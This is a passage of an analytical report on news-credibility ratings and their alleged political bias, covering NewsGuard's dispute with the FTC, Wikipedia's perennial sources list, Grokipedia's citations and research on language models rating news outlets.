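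The company has critics on the left too. Consortium News, a left-leaning site that often criticises US foreign policy, sued NewsGuard in 2023 over a low rating based largely on its coverage of Ukraine. The site objected that the warning appeared beside everything it had published, though NewsGuard had disputed only a handful of articles. It also sued the US government, which had paid NewsGuard for data on foreign disinformation, and claimed that the two had worked together to suppress its reporting. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. That reasoning makes it hard for any outlet to win damages over a score it thinks is unfair.

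A rater could be unfair to the mainstream right and the anti-war left at the same time, so criticism from both sides isn't evidence of balance, although NewsGuard mentions it as though it were.

### Testing the charge

A 27-point gap between left and right could come from a biased rater or from a real difference between the outlets, as could unequal flag rates from a toxicity classifier. An average also depends heavily on which outlets are in it. If four conservative outlets score 85 and a fifth scores 20, their average is 72, which makes the group look mediocre even though most of the outlets score well.

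NewsGuard's pairs show that a conservative outlet can score well and beat a liberal rival, so the ratings don't always favor liberal outlets. But the pairs don't settle whether the ratings are biased, because NewsGuard chose them, and a rater could put Fox above MSNBC and still apply different standards to conservative and liberal outlets.

Court cases provide some evidence that doesn't come from raters. In April 2025 a Delaware judge ruled that Newsmax had broadcast false and defamatory claims about Dominion, a maker of voting machines, and Newsmax later agreed to pay the company $67 million. Newsmax made those claims on television, while the score of 20 is for its website, but the ruling still makes it harder to attribute the low score to politics alone. Fox News paid Dominion $787.5 million over similar broadcasts, yet NewsGuard rates it above MSNBC, which would be surprising if NewsGuard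 were determined to punish conservatives.

Another approach is to check whether different raters agree. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites and found that they generally correlated highly. The raters included Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, which have their own methods and staff. Lin and colleagues then combined the sets into a single ranking of 11,520 websites. If several raters rank an outlet near the bottom, its low NewsGuard rating is unlikely to be an arbitrary decision by one company.

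Agreement cannot show that the raters are politically fair, however. Most of them come from journalism, fact-checking or universities, and they may share the same blind spots. Correlation is also surprisingly bad at detecting this kind of bias. Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning outlets are equally reliable, and true reliability varies between outlets with a standard deviation of 20 points. One rater scores every outlet correctly. Another subtracts ten points from each right-leaning outlet, and these make up half the list. The deduction has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the correlation between the two raters is

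20/√(20² + 5²) ≈ 0.97.

By that figure, the raters agree almost perfectly, even though one of them is plainly biased. If both subtracted the ten points, the correlation would be exactly 1. So the study by Lin and colleagues is good evidence that ratings reflect something other than chance or one firm's taste, but weak evidence about whether they include a moderate penalty for conservative outlets.

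A better test would take random articles from outlets on both sides, remove the outlets' names, and have people of both parties look for errors. If conservative outlets had the same error rates as liberal ones but lower scores, the critics would be right. A later section discusses studies that asked politically mixed groups to rate outlets. On the present evidence, NewsGuard's very low scores look easier to defend than the exact size of the average gap between liberal and conservative outlets.

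### The FTC's theory of collusion

The FTC's case is about competition between advertising agencies, and it does not claim that a biased rating is illegal. Any agency may decide by itself to keep its clients' adverts off a website. But if the largest agencies agree to do so, the website loses most of its possible revenue at once, and advertisers who want a different policy have no other large agency to switch to. Such an agreement can be unlawful under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

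According to the FTC, from 2018 the agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu and their rivals Omnicom and IPG used two trade associations to set a common "Brand Safety Floor". The FTC says sites carrying "misinformation" fell below the floor and risked losing all advertising from the agencies' clients. It also says NewsGuard and a similar organisation, the Global Disinformation Index, used the misinformation label to promote defunding viewpoints they disliked. The FTC did not name either organisation as a defendant in that case.

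NewsGuard says it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that advertisers use to avoid unsuitable sites. If that is right, its own ratings can't have shifted much advertising money, though much larger companies could still have agreed to act on a list it supplied. No court has tried the central factual question of whether they did, because the advertising agencies settled.

### From the records demand to the lawsuit

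On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It had 31 parts and covered the whole period since the company's founding. The FTC wanted the documents behind every rating, the names of NewsGuard's customers, its communications with them and its financial records. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages but resisted the rest, especially the customer list. It feared officials would pressure the customers next.

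The FTC was also reviewing Omnicom's purchase of IPG, which would create the world's largest advertising agency. In June 2025 the FTC proposed to allow the merger on condition that the new company did not direct advertising according to publishers' "political or ideological viewpoints". Newsmax complained that this wording would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. The FTC's final order in September defined these viewpoints to include views about "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

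The change matters well beyond advertising. The June wording was about slant, but the September wording also treats a judgment about accuracy as a political viewpoint, which makes a reliability rating a kind of slant label by definition. Critics who see fact-checking as disguised politics would consider that realistic. But an agency bound by the order can't avoid a hoax site on the ground that a rater found it false, unless its client asks.

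In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson gives different reasons for the new wording. He says that the merger would make collusion easier, that commenters had warned the first draft might not prevent it, and that the final text applies to every rating organisation without naming NewsGuard. NewsGuard says the only commenters who wanted a stricter order were Newsmax and groups that Newsmax funds. Ferguson also cites a comment from the British broadcaster GB News.

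NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on February 6, 2026. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, represents NewsGuard. To show unconstitutional retaliation, NewsGuard has to prove that its speech was protected, that the FTC did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the FTC did so because of the speech.

Its evidence for the last point is mainly what Ferguson said. In November 2024, before he became chairman, he wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In April 2025 he described how regulators can investigate companies and cost them a lot of money, so that the easiest course for the companies is to "Do what we say". NewsGuard's legal costs have approached 30% of what it earns from advertising clients, and one long-standing client said it would not renew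 because of "recent developments".

In March 2026, the FTC rejected NewsGuard's request to cancel the demand. Ferguson wrote the decision himself, and so ruled on whether his own statements showed a retaliatory motive. He argued that the statements showed only an interest in enforcing antitrust law, that sixteen other organisations had received demands, and that NewsGuard had not changed anything it published. The number of other recipients is a fair point against the claim that the FTC singled NewsGuard out. But Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* reports that, at a hearing, the FTC's lawyer could name only one other demand of similar breadth, which went to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media. At the same hearing, NewsGuard's lawyer said the company had in fact stopped publishing one kind of report,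 on misinformation in domestic advertising.

Media Matters had already won a preliminary injunction in August 2025 from a judge who found a "straightforward First Amendment violation". That October, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), refused to suspend the injunction while the FTC appealed. The two cases are similar, but Media Matters could name an article, about adverts appearing beside antisemitic posts on X, that it believed had provoked the FTC. NewsGuard publishes ratings all the time, and Ferguson argues that it has not identified any one statement that prompted the demand.

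### May the government correct private bias?

NewsGuard's broadest argument comes from *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media companies could remove or downrank posts, largely because legislators thought the companies were biased against conservatives. The Court did not finally strike down either law, but sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis. The majority explained, however, that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech, and that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression" and then "un-bias" speech it considers biased.

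If that principle applies to ratings, it would protect even biased ones, so it does not matter whether Newsmax or NewsGuard is right about the score of 20. The remedy would be for critics to publish their own ratings. The same principle would protect conservative outlets if a future administration found their judgments about other media slanted.

Since *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not shield publishers from antitrust law when they combine to keep others out of the market. If the agencies did agree on a boycott, *Moody* would not excuse them. But the FTC's remedy is harder to defend because it restricts not only agreements between competitors but also how a single agency may use a rating it finds useful. The FTC has also described its orders as preventing advertising restrictions based on "biased and politically motivated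 criteria", which sounds a lot like the aim that *Moody* rules out.

The Court did not consider chatbots, and it expressly left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A chatbot's use of NewsGuard's list is closer to the editorial choices the Court protected, because people decided which outlets to leave out.

### The settlement and the appeal

In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu and filed settlements that the agencies had already accepted. Ferguson alone voted for the case at the FTC because the other commissioner did not take part. A federal court in Texas later approved all three settlements. They resemble the Omnicom order, and MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* notes that agencies may still consider a publisher's viewpoints if a client tells them to. An advertiser can therefore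 ask its agency to use NewsGuard's list, but the agency cannot make the list its default.

Within days, the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind it. It also dropped its demands to Media Matters and the Global Disinformation Index, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). NewsGuard was not satisfied, because the restrictions that kept agencies from using its ratings now covered three more of its largest potential customers. *A First Amendment Win*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, welcomes the withdrawal but also objects that the restrictions on the agencies remain.

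NewsGuard still wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have protected it until the case was decided. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused, holding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not repair, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. She did not decide whether the FTC had retaliated, and NewsGuard may ask again.

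NewsGuard appealed at once, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case on October 6, 2026, three months after the company's chatbot went on sale. The judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what kind of harm the investigation and the Omnicom settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. The appeal would decide only whether the company gets temporary protection, and the court could grant or refuse that without ruling on whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair.

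## Wikipedia's list of reliable and unreliable sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors also rate outlets. An AI company has to buy NewsGuard's ratings to use them, but Wikipedia's can affect AI systems even if the developers have never looked at them, because the systems learn from Wikipedia's articles and read them when they search. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) notes that Wikipedia made up 3% of the text GPT-3 was trained on. The search-data company Ahrefs counted roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia in AI answers, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

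If Wikipedia editors stop citing an outlet, a model can still learn from the outlet's own website. But a fact that only that outlet reported will probably be missing from Wikipedia, and so from the answers of a chatbot that relies on Wikipedia.

### How a discussion becomes a category

Since 2018, editors of the English-language Wikipedia have kept a list of "perennial sources", those whose reliability they have repeatedly argued about. In late 2025 it covered 880 web domains. The examples below are well-known outlets, sorted by how people usually describe their politics, although the editors' own categories do not mention political slant.

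| Category | What editors may do | Left-leaning examples | Right-leaning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it normally | *The Guardian*, *The Nation*, MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) | *Wall Street Journal*, *Daily Telegraph* |
| No consensus | Decide case by case | *Salon*, *Jezebel* | *National Review* |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about living people | *Daily Kos* | *The Federalist*, *The Daily Wire* |
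| Deprecated | Not cite it for facts, with narrow exceptions | Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone | *Daily Mail*, Newsmax, *Daily Caller* |

Blacklisting is a separate mechanism, mainly for sites that spam Wikipedia with links. The software blocks edits that link to a blacklisted site. The blacklist includes The Points Guy, a travel site, as well as Breitbart and Infowars, which editors have also deprecated.

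To change an outlet's category, an editor opens a "request for comment" on a public noticeboard. Others post evidence and arguments, often for weeks. Then one or more editors who took no part "close" the discussion by summarizing any consensus they find. They are supposed to weigh the arguments against Wikipedia's policies, not count votes. NewsGuard asks outlets for their side, which Wikipedia editors do not have to do. But the editors argue in public, and anyone can read the archive or start a new discussion later.

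Wikipedia's source categories allow exceptions. Its perennial sources list, titled *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, summarizes editors' discussions about sources and warns that "context matters tremendously". Editors deprecated Occupy Democrats in 2018, for example, but the site's entry still allows them to cite it for its own opinions. Deprecation still has large effects in practice. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, registered users who cite such a source may see a warning, and software may automatically undo the edit if the person has no account. In 2023, Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median time a citation to it survived fell by more than two-thirds.

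The list also covers much less of Wikipedia than one would expect from the arguments about it. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) cites a finding by the same team that only 23% of articles cite even one source from the list. A regional newspaper like the one that published the jail report would probably not be listed, so editors would judge the report under Wikipedia's general guideline on sources. Other language editions make their own choices about sources, and the Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media.

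### The *Daily Mail*, Fox News and the ADL

The *Daily Mail* was the first outlet that Wikipedia editors deprecated. Those who wanted to stop citing it pointed to its reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Opponents said it was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. In February 2017, a panel of five volunteers closed the discussion and ruled that editors should generally not use the paper as a reference. Editors may still cite it for what it says about itself.

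*The Times*, a rival newspaper, wrote that the decision seemed to reflect "dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions" more than concern for accuracy. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, defended the editors and said the *Mail* ran stories that "simply aren't true". The editors rate the *Daily Telegraph*, another right-leaning British newspaper, as generally reliable, which supports Wales's account.

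Fox News has taken up far more of the editors' time. In 2010 they decided that it was politically biased but generally reliable, drawing the distinction between slant and accuracy that critics accuse them of ignoring. By July 2020 many had changed their minds. They cited Fox's downplaying of the Covid-19 pandemic, its misinformation about climate change, and its reports of nonexistent "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. After a panel of administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, closed that discussion, editors could no longer treat Fox as generally reliable on politics and science. In 2022 they settled on "marginally reliable", which ruled out using Fox for exceptional claims. By June 2024 they had downgraded it again, to generally unreliable on politics and science. Editors can still cite Fox on other subjects, and the decision does not cover local Fox stations.

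In April 2024, editors began discussing the reliability of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that tracks antisemitism. About 120 editors took part over two months. Some defended the ADL in every context, while others called it "categorically unreliable". Critics objected that it had started counting pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents and that it used a definition of antisemitism they thought too broad. The administrator who assessed the consensus found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation that it did not retract.

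Editors put the ADL in a different category for each subject. They should normally not cite it on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic. They may cite it on antisemitism that does not involve Israel, and on American extremist groups. They may use the basic facts in its database of hate symbols, but not the detailed histories. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations protested. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, answered that it does not intervene in how editors classify sources.

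The ADL decision is harder to defend purely as a judgment of accuracy. Failing to retract a false statement is a matter of accuracy, but whether a protest counts as antisemitic depends partly on how antisemitism is defined, much as a toxicity label depends on what annotators think is rude. An editor who calls the ADL's count unreliable because its definition is too broad has taken a side in the dispute over how to define antisemitism.

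### The charge that the list excludes the right

The complaint that Wikipedia shuts out conservative sources reached Congress in 2025. In October, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about ideological bias. He contrasted the editors' high rating of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a left-leaning civil-rights group, with their blacklisting of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, had already asked the foundation for records about organised attempts to slant articles. The Media Research Center, which also accused NewsGuard of bias, called Wikipedia's source list a blacklist.

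Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales and has criticised it for years, proposed nine reforms that September. He wants editors to abolish source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject. He thinks the current rules confine articles to the outlook of a secular, progressive establishment.

In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, David Rozado measured the sentiment of the words that appear near public figures' names in Wikipedia articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises the result as a "mild to moderate tendency" to associate right-of-centre figures with more negative sentiment. Rozado also found some of the same associations in OpenAI's language models. His findings support the concern that Wikipedia's slant carries over into AI models, but they can't show that the source list caused the slant, because he didn't study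 the list.

Editors reply that they judge fact-checking and corrections, not opinions. They can point out that the list rates the *Wall Street Journal* near the top and Occupy Democrats near the bottom. Editors have also deprecated left-wing sites that attack US foreign policy, such as The Grayzone and MintPress News. The Heritage example is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because editors acted after press reports that Heritage planned to identify anonymous Wikipedia editors, and they feared that links to its websites could help it do so.

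Still, the lower categories contain more prominent American conservative outlets than liberal ones. Wikipedia's editors rank MSNBC above Fox News and the *Daily Kos* above the *Daily Caller*, while NewsGuard ranks both pairs the other way. The two could disagree without either being biased, because NewsGuard gives points for transparency and rates a whole site, whereas the editors judge Fox's political coverage separately. But the editors cannot cite NewsGuard to support these rankings.

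### What would separate slant from accuracy

Counting outlets by category cannot settle whether the list's verdicts are biased, partly because an outlet is listed only if editors keep arguing about it. For example, there might be ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning outlets, with five in each group unreliable. If editors discuss eight of the right-leaning outlets and four of the left-leaning ones, chosen at random from each side, and judge every one correctly, they will on average list four unreliable outlets on the right and two on the left, even though each side has five.

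The closest thing to a direct test is Yang and Colavizza's study of what editors cite, *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022). They matched citations to scores for outlets' political leaning and to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of their factual reporting. They found a moderate but systematic preference for liberal news sources, even after accounting for the factual ratings. If editors cared only about accuracy, and the ratings measured accuracy well, the preference should have shrunk or disappeared once the ratings were included.

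That result favours the critics, though not decisively. Only 10.4% of the citations could be matched to both scores. The factual ratings are coarse and can rest on as few as ten headlines and five stories per outlet. Two outlets with the same rating may differ considerably in accuracy, and editors may have noticed the difference. Large newspapers with many reporters also tend to have liberal audiences, so editors who only wanted the most detailed coverage would still cite liberal papers more often.

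Wikipedia's editors downgraded the technology website CNET in February 2023, after it turned out to have published error-filled articles written by AI. They kept its "generally reliable" rating for articles from before October 2020, when a new owner took over. This shows that editors can respond to a change in accuracy when politics is not involved. Researchers could test whether they do the same when it is involved by comparing the list with a blind count of errors, like the one suggested for NewsGuard.

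Decisions about sources also depend on which editors take part. Sverrir Steinsson, a political scientist, found that as Wikipedia hardened its stance against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, editors who had been more sympathetic to them lost disputes and left. He includes supporters of conservatism in that group. The remaining editors decide later cases. These departures may well have made Wikipedia more accurate, but they also leave fewer people to object if a decision goes too far.

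### What Grokipedia cites instead

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, as an alternative to what Musk called "legacy media propaganda". The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles and picks their sources. Musk said his team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all the roughly 885,000 articles from the launch and found that 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia.

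They then compared the two encyclopedias' citations using Wikipedia's own categories. The figure for controversial Wikipedia articles comes from a passage by Mantzarlis that DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
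| Controversial articles citing a blacklisted source | 2.0% | 21.7% |

Musk's supporters could fairly object that this judges Grokipedia by the rules it was meant to escape. Triedman also works part-time for an arm of the Wikimedia Foundation, as the paper discloses. But the result was similar using the combined expert ratings published by Hause Lin and colleagues, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to higher-quality sites. The last two rows of the table exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources and so has more chances to include a bad one. Not all blacklisted sources are extremist, either. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, but it cited the Hindu nationalist magazine *Swarajya*, which is also blacklisted, 6,369 times.

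Some of its citations would be bad by almost anyone's standard. Triedman and Mantzarlis found more than a thousand links to conversations with Grok itself. One is cited for a claim about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and that conversation began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues sorted nearly 600,000 citations by type of source, without rating the sources as good or bad. The citations came from 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles, using data from September 2026. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, while academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's and 10% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share of citations to advocacy groups and think tanks was 2.7 times Wikipedia's, and its share to posts, personal blogs and other user-generated material was 4.9 times Wikipedia's.

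Triedman and Mantzarlis seem to have found the opposite about academic sources, with 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Wikipedia's editors often cite scholarly books, sometimes with no link or with a link to Google Books, and only Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted those as academic. Mehdizadeh and colleagues sorted sources with an AI model, and people disagreed about many of the borderline cases, so small differences between categories mean little, though the academic gap is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

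A study by Mohammadi and Yasseri, announced by Trinity College Dublin in May 2026, compared nearly 18,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles. About two-thirds of the Grokipedia entries were substantially rewritten. On subjects such as religion and history, the rewritten entries cited news outlets further to the right than those cited by Wikipedia.

Grokipedia's wording also differs from Wikipedia's, sometimes leaning further right and sometimes further left. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a classifier to estimate whether each sentence in politicians' biographies seemed to be written by someone who supports conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten Republican biographies seemed more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with about half of Democratic ones. The most liberal politicians' biographies seemed more liberal on Grokipedia.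 The classifier cannot distinguish a sentence that endorses a politician's views from one that reports them, so part of the difference may come from sentences that only report those views.

### Who can correct the record

On Wikipedia, people who dislike a sentence can change it themselves, though others may change it back. On Grokipedia, they can only suggest a change, and Grok decides whether to accept it. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) describes this as a centralised review. The company behind Grok controls the model and its instructions. If Grok avoids an outlet, there is no public discussion the outlet can join or closing statement it can dispute.

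Grok initially decided on suggestions quickly, with a median time of about three minutes, but it stopped making decisions around April 24, 2026. DiResta and Robertson found 13,002 suggestions stuck in the queue, including requests to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. Some suggestions that Grok had accepted now appeared as "rejected", apparently because a mass rewrite in March had removed the passages they referred to. The company gave no public explanation. Grokipedia began accepting edits again in September, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), described a redesigned version on October 1.

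Wikipedia's editors deprecated Grokipedia early in the year. They objected that readers could not verify its claims and that citing it would be circular, since so much of its text came from Wikipedia. Chatbots do not have to follow that decision. By March 2026, Ahrefs had counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

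## Language models that rate news outlets

Grokipedia lets a language model choose its sources, and other developers have a practical reason to do something similar, because human raters can't keep up with the web. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) found that Hause Lin and colleagues' combined expert ratings covered 7,523 of the 5.5 million most popular websites in one ranking. Most of the other sites don't publish news, but a search can return any of them, and a model can score a page in seconds.

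A developer can have the model apply rules that people wrote. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a model that sorts each source cited in a chatbot's answer into one of six categories, such as scholarly, journalistic or informal, and flags state-controlled outlets. It flags RT, the Russian broadcaster, but not the BBC. A panel of experts devised the formula that turns these decisions into a score from 0 to 100. In most research on models as raters, researchers have instead asked the model how credible an outlet is without giving it any rules.

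### The audit of nine models

Yang and Menczer tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on the 7,523 sites, in a study whose final version appeared in 2025. They gave each model only a site's address and asked for a credibility rating between 0 and 1, with a short explanation. A model was supposed to answer −1 if it had no information about the site. In one case, GPT-4o gave reuters.com a 1.0, with the explanation that Reuters was known for accurate and unbiased reporting.

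Larger models answered −1 more often than smaller ones from the same company, mostly for obscure sites. Only 41% of the sites on the list got a rating from all nine models. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that the smaller models tended to make more mistakes. Some models rated sites they had failed to identify. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

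*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples of the reasons behind such guesses. A Llama model rated one little-known site low because it had found no sign that the site was reputable. Media Bias/Fact Check also rates that site low, but the same reasoning would count against the regional newspaper with the jail report if the model had no information about it. Llama also gave a low rating to the Bluegrass Institute, a free-market think tank in Kentucky that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly credible. It cited the institute's "clear ideological bias", treating slant as evidence of inaccuracy.

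The nine models ranked the outlets they all rated in much the same order. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation between the models and the human experts was only 0.50.

Yang and Menczer tested for political bias using 2,683 sites that they could class as left- or right-leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. Because the left-leaning sites had higher expert ratings, the researchers subtracted each site's expert rating from the model's rating and compared the differences across the two groups. Their abstract attributes a liberal bias to all nine models, but in the detailed results the bias was statistically significant in seven, not in GPT-4 or o1-mini. For most models, they report the statistical significance of the bias but not its size.

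The lean is also measured relative to expert ratings. If those ratings already penalise conservative outlets, as conservative critics say, the models add to the penalty, but if the ratings are too favourable to conservative outlets, part of the lean corrects for that.

An operator can create, reverse or reduce a political lean in a model's ratings by adding one sentence to the prompt. All nine models favoured right-leaning outlets when told they were Republicans, and eight favoured left-leaning outlets when told they were Democrats, much as personas changed hate speech judgments. When the models were told they were Independents, five showed no significant lean, and the ratings came closer to the experts' than they had with no identity. Averaging the ratings from all three identities worked about as well.

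### Tests of newer models

AI companies have since replaced all nine models. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit on the leading models of late 2026, but two later studies cover models somewhat newer than the original nine.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 news outlets' homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third of them. These errors affected right-leaning outlets more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training data, so models mistake legitimate conservative journalism for extremism or misinformation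 when it uses similar words. They don't think the errors show a partisan preference. Their explanation may well be right, but accurate conservative outlets still lose readers when models wrongly reject them.

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared ratings from three open models with those from Media Bias/Fact Check and from surveys of people in different political camps. The models agreed more with Media Bias/Fact Check than with the public. On 27 American outlets, their ratings were closer to the views of the centre-left than to those of other camps, while on 20 German outlets the pattern varied. The American result is hard to interpret with so few outlets. If centre-left readers agree with Media Bias/Fact Check more than other readers do, a model that only repeated its ratings would also look centre-left.

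### Why agreement with experts proves little

A model's training data may have included the experts' ratings, or articles based on them. That possibility weakens any claim by a developer that agreement with experts shows a model is a neutral judge. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, which would also explain why models from different companies agree so closely.

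Loru and colleagues found some support for this when they gave two of the models only the outlets' addresses, without the homepages. On F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77, so most of their success evidently did not depend on reading the homepages. More directly, Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the explanations that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B gave for its ratings and found that 1.8% mentioned at least one of the human rating sources used in the study, most often Media Bias/Fact Check, though a model can also repeat a rating without naming its source.

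Suppose half of all outlets are unreliable and the experts judge 80% of outlets correctly. If they call an outlet unreliable, they have an 80% chance of being right. If a second rater is equally accurate, makes mistakes independently and reaches the same verdict, the chance rises to 94%. If the second rater copied the first, it stays at 80%. If the second rater copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, it is about 86%.

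A correlation of 0.50 is too low for the models to be only copying expert lists. Still, nobody knows how much of their agreement comes from copying, so it is unclear how much that agreement should add to our confidence in a rating. Copying also removes a safeguard. NewsGuard asks an outlet for comment before it publishes a low score, but a model that has learned the score can apply it without attribution.

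### Changing only the name

If a model rates the *New York Times* above the *National Enquirer*, it may have responded to the quality of the articles or to the name. Comparing the ratings alone can't separate the two, because each outlet's name always comes with its own articles. Experiments can separate them by putting different names on the same text, much like the matched pairs used to test toxicity classifiers.

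Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, did this with models that read images. They made screenshots of six articles on subjects such as railways and coral, and changed only the name at the top of the page. They also wrote a well-sourced and a suspicious version of each article. The suspicious version gave the same facts but relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. They asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The table shows the chance that their main test model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, would answer yes, converted from its average log-odds.

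| Name on the page | Well-sourced article | Suspicious article |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, Reuters, *Guardian* or BBC | 99% | 83% |
| *Daily Mail*, *Daily Mirror*, *The Sun* or *National Enquirer* | 27% | 1% |

On the log-odds scale, the name mattered about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing. When the researchers asked whether an article cited specific named sources, the model's answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the name, so it could distinguish the two versions. The ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 across the seven models they tested.

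Liao and Cao call this a reliability failure, but they asked about the news source, and one careful article doesn't make the *National Enquirer* trustworthy. A publisher's record is also evidence about a single article, since a reader who knows that a newspaper often invents stories has good reason to doubt the next one. The experiment measures how much weight the model gives a publisher's name, but not whether that weight is justified. Some results are harder to defend, such as the model trusting the *Daily Mail* more than the *Daily Mirror* when Media Bias/Fact Check ranks them the other way round. Anyone can also put a famous newspaper's name on a bad article.

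The difficulty with Khan and colleagues' swaps was that real names carry a political reputation as well as a record of accuracy. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing the sources. They gave 13 open models two tables that described the same fictional person or thing but disagreed on one fact, such as a nationality, and attributed each table to a made-up government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. The models couldn't have learned the reputations of invented sources, so the preference was for the type of source.

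The models' preference for official sources would worry critics of those sources, such as the anti-war left. If it carries over to real reporting, a chatbot would favor a county's account of its jail over a former prisoner's. However, simply repeating the less trusted source's claim could reverse the preference.

Schuster and colleagues then asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when the two sources conflicted on a fact. Khan and colleagues also found that how closely models' choices matched their stated preferences varied widely. The ratings in Yang and Menczer's audit may therefore be a poor guide to which outlets a chatbot will follow, let alone which it will cite.

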